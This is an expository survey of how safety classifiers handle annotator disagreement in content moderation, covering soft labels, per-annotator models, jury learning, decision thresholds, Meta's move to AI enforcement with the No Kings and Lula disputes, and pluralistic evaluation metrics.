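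Soft labels don't require any extra annotation, but the developer has to keep the individual votes. If six annotators label an example "harmful" and four label it "acceptable", averaging the hard-label loss over the ten votes gives exactly the loss for a soft label of 60% "harmful" and 40% "acceptable".

A few votes give a poor estimate of annotators' opinion. With five annotators, the standard error of a 60 percent share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 22 percentage points, so a post with a soft label of 0.6 could easily be one that 40 or 80 percent of the annotator pool would call harmful. The error falls to about 15 points with ten annotators and to 5 with nearly 100. Training on soft labels can still work because these errors partly cancel out over thousands of posts, but the label for a single disputed slogan is a rough guess.

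### Measured gains from soft labels

Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, compared training on majority labels with training on soft labels for four tasks: detecting hate speech on the social network Gab, abuse of chatbots, irony, and the stance of news articles on controversial topics. Models trained on soft labels matched the annotators' split more closely on all four. For one model on the stance task, soft labels reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the split (0 is a perfect match) from 0.281 to 0.085, and average confidence from 70 to 63 percent. The lower confidence seems right because annotators often disagreed about these articles.

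The paper also reports that soft labels make models better at predicting the majority's answer, but this claim is less convincing. On Gab, one model's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "hate" and "not hate") rose from 48.6 with majority labels to 72.3 with soft ones. But a model that always answered "not hate" would have scored 47.8, so the majority-trained model had learned almost nothing. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a smaller model on majority labels from the same Gab dataset, and its precision and recall imply a macro-F1 of about 76. The improvement on Gab therefore seems to reflect a failed baseline and doesn't show that soft labels beat majority voting in general. On the chatbot conversations, soft labels raised one model's macro-F1 and lowered the other's by 12 points.

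In a newer study, *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found a trade-off in training on soft labels. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each comment as sexist or not. Soft labels left macro-F1 largely unchanged, but they brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments and moved them further away on unanimous ones. A platform that mostly wants to catch blatant abuse might therefore be better off with hard labels.

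Neither soft labels nor a separate output for each annotator reliably identified which comments were contested. The small panels may explain part of this. If exactly half of a community would call a comment sexist, three random members will still agree with each other a quarter of the time. If only a fifth would, the three will disagree almost half the time. Even a model with the true shares would often be wrong about whether a particular panel disagreed.

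Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent general model from OpenAI. Its macro-F1 was relatively close to that of the small trained models. But the trained models missed implicit sexism, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles, even when the prompt included the annotators' definition of sexism. An operator who chose between them by score alone could censor religious conservatives without noticing.

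### Two posts with the same soft label

Even with unlimited annotators, a soft label would leave out who disagreed. For example, a panel with equal numbers from two parties might label two posts as harmful or not harmful. If the panel splits along party lines on the first post, and each party splits evenly on the second, both posts get the same soft label of 0.5.

| | First party: harmful | Second party: harmful | Soft label |
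|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Post B | 90% | 10% | 0.5 |

Annotators within each party are evenly split on Post A. It may be an ambiguous joke, and a few words of context might resolve the disagreement. On Post B, annotators disagree along party lines, and more context probably wouldn't help. The classifier receives the same target for both posts, so these labels don't train it to treat them differently.

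Post B's label also depends on who is on the panel. If two thirds of the annotators came from the first party, its soft label would rise to 0.63, while Post A's would stay at 0.5. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object to soft labels for a similar reason in *Jury Learning*. They argue that classifier designers usually need to know who disagrees and why, not just how many people disagree.

### One output per annotator

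A model can keep that information by predicting each annotator's label separately. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built such a model using 27,665 Gab posts labelled by a pool of 18 annotators, with about three annotators labelling each post. A shared language model turned each post into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator used those numbers to predict that person's label. Each output layer learned only from the posts its annotator had labelled. For a new post, the model predicted all 18 labels and took the majority.

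This model reached an F1 of 59.5 on the majority's labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained directly on majority votes. It took only about two minutes longer to train. Training a separate model for each of the eighteen annotators gave an F1 of only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

The two main models, one trained on majority labels and the other with 18 outputs, disagreed on 1,945 posts. The 18-output model matched the annotators' majority on about two thirds of them. Among the political posts, the majority-trained model classified "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" as hate, though only a quarter of the annotators had. It also flagged "Agreed. Traitors deserve to be shot. PERIOD.", which a third of them had called hate. The 18-output model passed both because only 7 of its outputs predicted hate for each post, short of a majority. But it also passed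 "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which every annotator had called hate.

The variation among the 18 predicted votes also provides a measure of uncertainty. It correlated with disagreement among the annotators more strongly than standard measures of a model's confidence did.

This approach needs many labels from each person. The Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 labelled posts each. On a dataset of emotions in Reddit comments, where some of the 82 annotators had given fewer than 100 labels, the same design did better than majority training on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped everyone with 1,000 labels or fewer, it did better on four, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* similarly gives outputs only to the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts each.

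To model annotators individually, a developer would want a few people who each label thousands of posts, but getting a good mix of political opinions calls for thousands of people, even if each labels only a few. Even if the 18 Gab annotators were modelled well, their politics might represent hardly anyone else's.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues get around this by pooling information across annotators, much as a film service predicts someone's ratings from those of similar viewers. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. Most annotators rated only about 20 comments. The model combines a comment's text with what it has learned about the annotator and the annotator's groups, including race, gender and political affiliation.

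The operator then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six liberals and six conservatives. The software randomly draws many juries with this makeup from the annotator pool and predicts each juror's rating. It averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages.

On comments left out of training, the model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which predicts the same rating for everyone, was off by 0.90. A version given people's groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from using information about individuals, which fits the earlier warning about the ecological fallacy.

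Jury learning can distinguish Post A from Post B. A jury with six members from each party would probably split evenly on both posts. If the operator moved one seat from the second party to the first, the expected share of jurors who call Post B harmful would rise from 50 to 57 percent, but the share for Post A would not change. The system can search for the smallest change in seats that would reverse a decision. For Post B, changing a single seat might be enough, which would show the operator that the decision depends on the jury's politics.

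Someone still has to decide who is on the jury. When Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, the juries from 16 of them changed 14 percent of the classifier's decisions. These moderators mostly changed the jury's race and gender. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members in the original dataset, but the shares of liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly from it. The 14 percent figure is therefore little evidence of how balancing juries politically would affect decisions.

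The system also lets operators change the jury by topic, such as by seating more women for posts about women's issues. Doing this with political parties could go badly, because giving each party extra seats for posts that attack it would give it the most power over its own critics. The jurors' votes are also only predictions based on old ratings, so nobody knows how accurate they would be for a slogan that appeared last week.

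### Grouping annotators by how they label

Jury learning requires developers to know their annotators' politics, which many datasets don't record. Belay and colleagues instead use the labels alone to group annotators. They calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of annotators on the posts both labelled, treat lower agreement as greater distance, and use a standard algorithm to sort the annotators into clusters, usually three. Each cluster gets one label per post and one output in the model, and the final answer is the majority of the outputs.

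In the earlier example with 100 posts, the six annotators in the majority agree perfectly with each other, as do the four in the minority, but kappa between the two groups is only 0.55. Clustering would tend to separate the groups and give the four their own outputs, whereas Dawid and Skene's algorithm would rate the four as annotators who miss half of all harmful posts.

Clustering also changes how much each annotator's vote counts. One of the datasets, a collection of Nigerian Pidgin tweets, had eleven annotators, and the algorithm split these annotators into clusters of three, three and five. Since each cluster gets one vote, the votes of people in the smaller clusters count for more. This weighting might protect a political minority, but it could also give a third of the vote to three people who misread the instructions in the same way.

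Across 13 hate speech datasets, the best version's reported macro-F1 averaged 73.9, compared with 61.2 for majority voting. More than half of that gap comes from two datasets, the Gab posts and a collection in isiZulu, where the models trained on majority votes scored about the same as if they had given every text the same label. Seven of the datasets had too few annotators to cluster, so the method gave each annotator their own output.

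On the other six datasets, which allow a fairer comparison, majority voting averaged 64.3, one output per annotator averaged 71.5, and one output per cluster averaged 72.1. Clustering seems to give roughly the same benefit as modelling individuals, with fewer outputs. Belay and colleagues scored every model by how well it recovered the majority's label, so the results don't show whether the clusters captured the minority's views.

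### Predicting the split with a language model

All these methods need several labels for at least some posts, which developers often don't have. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives data on people's preferences between chatbot answers as an example. If a language model could predict how annotators would split, developers could add soft labels to old datasets at almost no cost.

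In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with four small open models. The texts included tweets about Brexit and immigrants, labelled by six annotators, and the 2020 tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree*. The researchers asked the models for a single label, a list of individual votes or a probability for each label, with or without a few labelled examples in the prompt.

The models were poor at predicting disagreement. When asked for probabilities, they kept returning the same few values, such as 0.9 and 0.1. When asked for individual votes, they often returned identical ones. The researchers got closer to the annotators' split by asking for one label and calculating the probability the model gave each option.

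Labelled examples didn't reliably help. In the best setups that asked for probabilities, adding examples raised accuracy on the Brexit tweets from 70 to 83 percent but lowered it on the 2020 tweets from 75 to 50 percent. Examples chosen for annotator disagreement gave inconsistent results, perhaps because the models couldn't find a pattern in them.

The paper also reports that, on the 2020 tweets, its best setup beat the models trained specifically for a shared task called LeWiDi, with a cross-entropy of 0.24 compared with 0.47. The 0.24 can't be right if both figures use the soft-label loss. Annotators were unanimous on only 42 percent of those tweets, and even a four-to-one split has an entropy of 0.50, so no model could average below about 0.29. The failures the paper reports are more believable, but they come from models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show that today's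 largest models would fail too.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* that training works better than prompting. Their model gives a label, a reason and a confidence between 0.5 and 1. They first train it on labelled examples, including the 2020 tweets, giving the majority's label less weight when annotators disagreed. They then reward it partly for how closely its confidence matches the annotators' split.

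A model that called the courthouse post harmful with 0.95 confidence would get 0.65 of that part of the reward, and with 0.6 confidence it would get all of it. If it called the post acceptable with 0.6 confidence, it would get 0.8, which is more than it would get for agreeing with the majority at 0.95 confidence. Lu and colleagues report that the method made models less overconfident on borderline texts without making their labels less accurate. But the confidence is still a single number, so Posts A and B would look the same.

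### Who sits on the panel

No method can recover opinions that none of the annotators held. When Weerasooriya and colleagues ran a trial, it attracted mostly Democrats, so a developer who accepts anyone who signs up may unknowingly train on labels that come mostly from one party's supporters.

*Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation* (Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether politically mixed teams label better. The researchers told 468 American workers that a website was banning political content and asked them to identify such content among 1,149 tweets from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Up to three people labelled each tweet, and the mix of parties was random. The researchers compared majority voting with a "one-yes" rule, under which a tweet counts as political if anyone on the team says it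 is.

Majority voting was no better than relying on individuals. Under the one-yes rule, the odds of labelling a tweet correctly were more than twice as high for mixed teams as for teams whose members all had the same affiliation. That is encouraging, but the analysis didn't adjust for team size. A team of three is more likely to be mixed than a team of two, and it has one more member who could say yes.

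The results for the one-yes rule are also strange because one-yes teams caught only about 40 percent of the political tweets, while individuals caught about 70 percent. A rule that accepts any single yes should catch more tweets than individuals do, so the researchers may have calculated something other than what they describe. The workers were also identifying political content, for which the researchers had an answer key, rather than judging harm. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that mixed panels produce better harm labels.

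The case for mixed panels depends more on what the labels should represent. If a soft label should show what share of the public objects to a post, the panel must resemble the public, or the developer must weight each party's votes to match its share of the population. If two thirds of a panel came from the first party, weighting would correct Post B's label, provided each party's annotators are typical of it.

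Panels also have to be large enough. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychology estimates how reliable the average of n annotators is, given the reliability r of one:

reliability of the average = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators who gave their own views had a kappa of 0.20. If that is roughly the reliability of one annotator, the combined labels of five would have a reliability of 0.56, and it would take 16 annotators to reach 0.80. With detailed guidelines, kappa was 0.78, so two annotators would be enough to reach 0.80. A company therefore needs a much larger panel to measure opinion than to enforce a written rule.

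High reliability only means that another panel from the same pool would give a similar average. Sixteen Democrats could easily meet the standard without showing what any Republican thinks. To detect a partisan split on a single post, the developer needs enough people from each party. With six from each, as in the YouTube study, the standard error of the gap between the parties can reach 29 percentage points. The 80-point gap on Post B would still be clear, but the developer could not distinguish a 20-point gap from chance without pooling many similar posts.

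## From a score to a decision about a post

Even when a classifier accurately reproduces a split among annotators, the operator still has to decide what to do with the post. Most operators do this by choosing a threshold, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and leaving it up is a mistake with probability p. Removal therefore has the lower expected cost when

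p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful removal)

which rearranges to

p > cost of a wrongful removal / (cost of a wrongful removal + cost of a miss)

If the operator considers a wrongful removal three times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. The second courthouse post scored 0.74, so it would narrowly stay up. If a miss were three times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold would be 0.25, and the post would come down along with many that are probably acceptable.

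Only the ratio between the harm of missing a violation and the harm of a wrongful removal matters, but no dataset contains that ratio, so somebody has to choose it. It also varies from post to post. Missing a real threat against a defendant could lead to a death, while missing an insult does far less harm. Wrongly removing a campaign post the day before an election does more damage than removing it in a quiet month, because putting it back a week later doesn't help. Democrats and Republicans may well disagree about the ratio too, which would explain why Democrats wanted to remove more than Republicans did in the survey by Solomon and colleagues.

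The formula also needs a score that works as a probability, meaning that about three quarters of the posts that score 0.75 should break the rule. Perspective's scores were not guaranteed to meet this condition, so an operator would first have to review a sample of posts at each score and rescale the scores to match.

### When the score is a share of people

A classifier trained on soft labels might give the courthouse post a 0.6 because about six in ten people would object to it. The score estimates that share, not a probability. Even if the operator knew the share exactly, they might still not know what to do about the post.

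A similar formula applies if everyone who objects to a post suffers a harm a when it stays up, and everyone else suffers a harm b when it comes down. If s is the share who object, removal does less total harm when s > b / (a + b). With b three times as large as a, the threshold is again 0.75, but it now works as a supermajority vote, in which the post comes down only if more than three quarters of people object.

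The effect of further checking also depends on what the score means. If p is 0.6 because the classifier couldn't tell a quotation from a threat, a reviewer who opens the thread can often settle the matter, but if 0.6 is the share of people who object, the reviewer only adds another opinion.

A vote also counts everyone equally, including people whom the post doesn't affect. An insult aimed at 2 percent of the population might stay up because it bothers few others, while an unpopular group's harmless slogan might come down because it bothers 80 percent. Rules about protected traits exist partly to prevent the first outcome, and free speech exceptions partly to prevent the second. The share of people who object is therefore a poor substitute for a rule, though it's a reasonable guide to how the public would receive a decision.

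### Options between keeping and removing

An operator can also show a post to fewer people. Keep the costs at 3 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a miss, and suppose that reducing a post's reach prevents half the harm if it breaks the rule and costs 0.5 if it doesn't. Reducing its reach then has an expected cost of 0.5 whatever p is. Leaving the post alone costs p, and removing it costs 3(1 − p), so the cheapest action depends on p as follows:

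| Probability that the post breaks the rule | Cheapest action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | Leave it alone |
| 0.50 to 0.83 | Reduce its reach |
| Above 0.83 | Remove it |

Without this option, the operator would have removed every post scoring above 0.75. Posts between 0.75 and 0.83 now stay up with a smaller audience, but posts between 0.50 and 0.75, which the operator would have left alone, also lose part of their audience. The milder penalty therefore affects more posts. It's also harder to contest, because the writer may never find out about it.

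Labels leave the post in place and add information, and they work best when that information is factual. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* calls for better labelling of deceptive AI-generated content during conflicts, where the question is whether footage is real. A label reading "may incite violence" on the courthouse post would instead commit the company to one side of the argument over its meaning.

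User settings work well with a score that measures how many people object to a post. Bluesky, for example, lets readers choose whether to hide posts with certain labels, put them behind a warning or see them normally. Readers who dislike the courthouse post could hide it without removing it for everyone else. But these settings only protect readers from seeing a post. If the courthouse post does summon a mob, the defendant can't protect himself by hiding it.

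Operators can also require more than one warning sign before they act. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says it will remove QAnon and Antifa content "when combined with content-level threat signals". A post that says only "Proud antifa" would not meet that condition.

Finally, the classifier can abstain and pass the post to a person. Suppose a human review costs 0.3 on the same scale and always gives the right answer. If the only alternatives are removing the post and leaving it up, review has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.3 and 0.9. A review that costs 0.75 or more never lowers the expected cost, because the operator's best choice without review has an expected cost of at most 0.75.

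Assuming the reviewer is right works well enough when a written rule covers the post and the classifier only lacked context. It fails for Post B, where a single reviewer's decision would depend mostly on the reviewer's party. Such posts need to go to people who can write the missing rule, or at least to a politically mixed panel. Qwen3Guard's middle label could trigger that escalation, but its strict and loose modes convert the label into a yes or a no.

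### Requiring agreement from both sides

X's Community Notes needs a way to tell which raters usually disagree, since a note must win support from both sides. In the basic version of its algorithm, the software predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generously the user rates notes, and i_n is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. The two f values place the user and the note on a scale, which often resembles left against right. The software infers this scale from which users approve of the same notes, without any data on their politics. The method is a form of matrix factorisation, because it approximates a huge, mostly empty table of users and notes with a few numbers for each row and column.

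When a user and a note are on the same side, f_u × f_n is positive, so this term accounts for approval that comes from sharing a side. Training also penalises large values, most heavily for the i terms, so a note gets a high i_n only for support that that term can't explain. In the original design, a note needed an i_n of at least 0.40.

For a simplified example, suppose that μ is 0.3, that users sit at either +1 or −1 on the scale, and that none is unusually generous. Leaving out the penalties, two notes with 100 ratings each would come out like this:

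| | Helpful, first side | Helpful, second side | Helpful overall | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.20 |
| Note 2 | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 | 75% | 0.45 |

X would publish only the second note, although the first has more support.

A developer could apply the same formula to harm labels by replacing notes with posts and "helpful" with "harmful". A post would get a high i_n only if people on both sides called it harmful. Adding more annotators from one party would raise Post B's soft label but, in this simplified version, leave its i_n unchanged. The i_u term could also account for much of the difference in strictness between Democrats and Republicans, so that what remains in their ratings reflects the priorities they share.

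The operator still has to choose a default for contested posts, because the formula doesn't set one. They all stay up if the operator removes only what both sides call harmful, and they all come down if it keeps only what both sides call acceptable.

The main objection to bridging is that nothing wins agreement from both sides on the most divided subjects. Accurate notes on Community Notes already do worse on polarising topics. With harm labels, a threat against a hated politician could stay up because his opponents called it a joke. A company arguably has weak grounds for removing political insults and slogans if only one side objects, but a person's protection from threats shouldn't depend on his opponents' sympathy. A religious minority may also be too small to affect the scale, so its members could not block attacks on them or removals of their own posts. Bridging therefore looks more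 useful for discretionary decisions, after the operator has applied firm rules on threats.

### Meta's move to language models

Most decisions on large platforms involve no such negotiation, and at Meta people make a shrinking share of them. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

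Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June. Meta aimed to reach at least 90 percent for some categories of violation by the end of the year.

Meta says that its models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on which mistakes they make. If "mistakes" covers both wrongful removals and misses, these invented figures would fit both claims:

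| | Human reviewers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found, out of 330 | 280 | 308 |
| Violations missed | 50 | 22 |
| Acceptable posts removed | 50 | 65 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 87 |
| Cost, if a wrongful removal counts triple | 200 | 217 |

In this example, the models make fewer mistakes and find more violations, but they also remove 30 percent more acceptable posts. They are worse by the operator's weighting of errors. Meta's real figures may be very different, but the two percentages alone don't rule out this outcome.

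The percentages are also averages, and many of the cases behind them could be scams or nudity, where reviewers seldom disagree for political reasons. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the training data included reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If both groups of reviewers shared a political lean, the models could learn it, and Meta would count the resulting decisions as accurate.

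Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June, so about one action in eleven or twelve was wrong by Meta's own standard. Meta had earlier preferred to report mistakes as a share of everything people posted, and said it wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of that content in a quarter. With hundreds of billions of posts, even that rate could mean more than a hundred million mistakes.

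A precision of 91 percent is an average over all removals, and errors can be much more common among the closest calls. If a platform removes everything that scores above 0.75 and its scores are accurate, about a quarter of the removals just above the threshold will be wrong. The average also doesn't measure political disagreement. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company's own labellers decide whether a sampled post broke the rules, and a third person breaks the tie if two disagree. A post that split labellers along party lines would count as a correct removal or a mistake, depending on the third person's decision.

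Some employees dispute the benefits. They told the Financial Times that the rollout was too fast and had too little oversight. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* relays one insider's complaint that the models still remove or hide harmless content. Others told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English. Layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two thirds, according to the article as Heer (2026) quotes it in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Dupré (2026) reports that one employee said even people with contacts inside the company now struggled to get a mistake fixed. Meta rejects the criticism and says that users can appeal.

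The employees can see failures that outsiders can't, but a few anonymous statements don't give an error rate. Outside counts don't give one either. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Takedowns may have risen that steeply, or more people may have learned where to report them.

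### The No Kings suspension

On October 17, 2026, the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held a national day of action to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. The page came back after about 90 minutes, but organisers couldn't use the account until after 5:30 p.m.

Meta apologised, and Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, at first blamed a burst of posts, shares or comments well above normal levels. A day later, he gave a different explanation, that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and that Meta's network security systems had identified this as bot activity. Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026) notes that he didn't specify which tool it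 was, who was running it or what it was doing for the account.

If Stone's second explanation is right, the system suspended the account because of the speed of its requests, so the suspension isn't evidence about a speech classifier. A cooking account with the same traffic could have been suspended too. The timing might also have an innocent explanation, since organisers would have been unusually active that day. But in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) also asked why #NoKings had stopped showing content on Instagram's desktop site that afternoon, and a block on one account wouldn't obviously cause that.

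Meta and the coalition also disagree about why the account was restored. Meta credits an automated review about an hour after the suspension, while the coalition says Meta acted only after a public backlash. The coalition asked Meta to release its enforcement logs and disclose any contact with the Trump administration about the protests. CREW (2026), a watchdog group in Washington, filed a records request about the administration's possible involvement. Neither request is evidence that the government had a role.

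### Lula's campaign in Brazil

A week earlier, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign had accused Meta before Brazil's Superior Electoral Court of favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign alleged that Meta had restricted sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited Meta's automatic translation, which had changed "future prisoner" to "future president" in a comment about Bolsonaro. Panho (2026), in *TSE ordena que Meta trate de forma igual campanhas*, adds that Meta's AI had refused to make montages about Lula.

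On October 15 the court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally, with a fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000) for each day it failed to comply. Four days later the court found Meta's answer insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove compliance. The daily fine could rise to a million reais, according to Gemin (2026), in *Igualdade*. Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts.

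The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. That is better evidence of unequal treatment than the complaints from Lula's campaign. But Bolsonaro's campaign also told the court that Meta had treated it unfairly. Lula won the runoff on October 25, and in early November the court had still not decided whether to fine Meta.

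Electoral prosecutors argued that differences in the errors between candidates undermined the technical explanation. But a technical fault can easily affect only one candidate. For example, a filter meant to stop fake images of a sitting president would block montages of Lula and allow the same montages of his opponent. This would treat the candidates unequally even if nobody intended to favour Bolsonaro. The Dispute Index's *Lula's campaign alleges Meta disadvantaged it; Meta cites technical errors* (2026) concludes that its sources don't establish what caused the restrictions or whether they were deliberate.

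The complaints also concern several different systems. A translation error, a refused image and a restricted advertising account could have unrelated causes, and perhaps none involved a classifier that scored political speech.

### Records that could settle such disputes

An outsider would first need to know which system acted. For each restriction, a useful log would give the time, the rule, the signal that triggered it, any score and threshold, and any later human decision. For No Kings, such a log could show whether the automated review came before the backlash and whether anything limited the hashtag.

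Outsiders can't tell from one account's log whether Meta treated it unequally, so they would also need a comparison. Meta could report how many other accounts made requests at four times the normal rate that day, and what share of them it suspended. If it suspended nearly all of them, whatever their politics, Stone's explanation would be much more convincing. Claims of reduced reach would need different evidence, because views may have dropped only because people lost interest. Meta would have to show when its systems limited a post's distribution and how they treated similar posts from the other political side.

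In Brazil, the promised human reviews could supply part of the comparison. If Meta published how many automatic restrictions each campaign received and how many the reviewers reversed, outsiders could see whether Meta had acknowledged more mistakes against one side. They would still need the restricted material to judge the cases in which the reviewers upheld the restriction.

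## Testing a classifier when there is no single right answer

Most published scores for safety classifiers are based on comparing each verdict with a single answer per post, usually the one most annotators chose. That is a good test for posts on which nearly all annotators agree, but on the others it ignores the annotators in the minority.

Suppose 20 people label 100 posts. Eighteen of the people belong to a larger group and always vote alike, and the other two belong to a smaller group.

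| | People | Posts on which the classifier matches each person | Matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 18 | 95 of 100 | 1,710 of 1,800 |
| Smaller group | 2 | 45 of 100 | 90 of 200 |
| Everyone | 20 | | 1,800 of 2,000 |

The classifier matches 90 percent of all the labels, but for the two people in the smaller group it is wrong on 55 posts out of 100, which is worse than flipping a coin. It would score 95 percent against the majority's answers, because the larger group outvotes these two whenever they disagree.

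Real classifiers show a milder version of this. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* trained a classifier on the majority labels in HateXplain that was 69 percent accurate overall. Its accuracy was 80 percent on the half of the test set where all three annotators agreed and 58 percent on the other half. As with the 2020 tweets, some of that gap is unavoidable, but the classifier was also overconfident. Its confidence averaged 71 percent when it was wrong about posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive".

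### Removing annotators' inconsistency

A tester could instead score the classifier against every individual label, but that would penalise it for annotators' careless clicks as well as for their real differences of opinion. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to separate the two by estimating each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if asked about the same post many times without remembering earlier answers.

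The method starts with annotators who labelled the same item twice. If a person departs from their primary label with probability f, two of their labels will differ whenever exactly one of them is a departure. For a yes-or-no question, the rate r at which people contradict themselves is therefore 2f(1 − f), which gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Jigsaw's collection of comments contains 100,696 repeated labels. On comments that between 55 and 60 percent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time, so f is about 0.18. The next step corrects the observed share p of "toxic" labels:

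corrected share = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

With that value of f, the courthouse post's share would rise from 0.60 to about 0.65. The tester then draws, say, ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and scores the classifier against all of them.

The correction lowered a popular toxicity classifier's AUC from 0.973 against the majority's labels to 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. Gordon and colleagues also scored a hypothetical classifier that always returns the majority's answer. Its AUC fell from 1 to 0.734, and its recall was only 0.494, because just over half of all "toxic" judgments were about comments that most annotators had judged non-toxic.

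Carelessness explains little of this loss. Without correction for inconsistency, the imaginary classifier's AUC was 0.697, so correcting for it recovered only a small part of the loss. The same test lowered scores only slightly on tasks with firmer answers. A classifier that always gave the majority's answer was still 99.7 percent accurate on the meanings of ambiguous words and 91.1 percent accurate on the contents of photographs.

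The imaginary classifier achieves the highest possible accuracy but not the highest possible AUC, which measures ranking, although Gordon and colleagues describe its results as the best any classifier could achieve. A classifier that returned the exact share of people who object would rank comments better than one that returned only the majority's yes or no, so its AUC could exceed 0.734. The imaginary classifier's AUC also depends on how the researchers estimate f. It was 0.806 when they inferred f from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels.

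The researchers tested the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, because repeated labels give a better estimate of that person's primary label. The correction moved AUC about 36 percent closer to the value calculated from those labels, which is a useful but far from complete improvement.

The method can also remove sincere minority objections to political speech, because it sets the corrected share to zero whenever the observed share is smaller than f. If annotators depart from their primary labels 12 percent of the time, the average in Jigsaw's data, and one in ten people sincerely objects to a post, the corrected test set will contain no objectors. Gordon and colleagues reduce this risk by estimating f separately for comments with similar splits, since people are presumably more consistent on comments that look clear-cut. They can't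 eliminate it, because the formula doesn't use any information about which dissenters were consistent.

### Scores for groups and for distributions

Accuracy per group is the simplest of the pluralistic measures, which test a classifier against the judgments of several groups:

accuracy for group g = labels from g that the classifier matches / all labels from g

For the 20 people above, the two results are 95 and 45 percent. If a developer publishes both, or at least the lower one, the average no longer hides the result for the smaller group.

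Averages can also conceal which way a model leans. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) measures how much a model's safety scores vary between groups:

sensitivity = (1/K) × Σ (average score for group k − overall average)²

Here K is the number of groups. If a model's average score is 0.7 for one group and 0.5 for another, the sensitivity is 0.01. Like the gap in flag rates, this number doesn't show which group got the higher score, so it needs to appear alongside the group averages. A high value isn't necessarily good, because a model's scores can differ between groups in ways that the people in those groups don't.

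If the classifier predicts a split instead of a verdict, the tester can measure the distance between the predicted and observed shares. The Manhattan distance adds up the gaps over all the labels:

distance = Σ |predicted share − observed share|

For the courthouse post, which 60 percent of annotators labeled "harmful" and 40 percent "acceptable", a prediction of 80 and 20 percent has a distance of 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

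Manhattan distance works badly for ratings on a scale because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. Suppose everyone rates a post 5 out of 5 for harm. A prediction that everyone will choose 4 has a Manhattan distance of 2, and so does a prediction that everyone will choose 1. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones, so it is 1 for the first prediction and 4 for the second.

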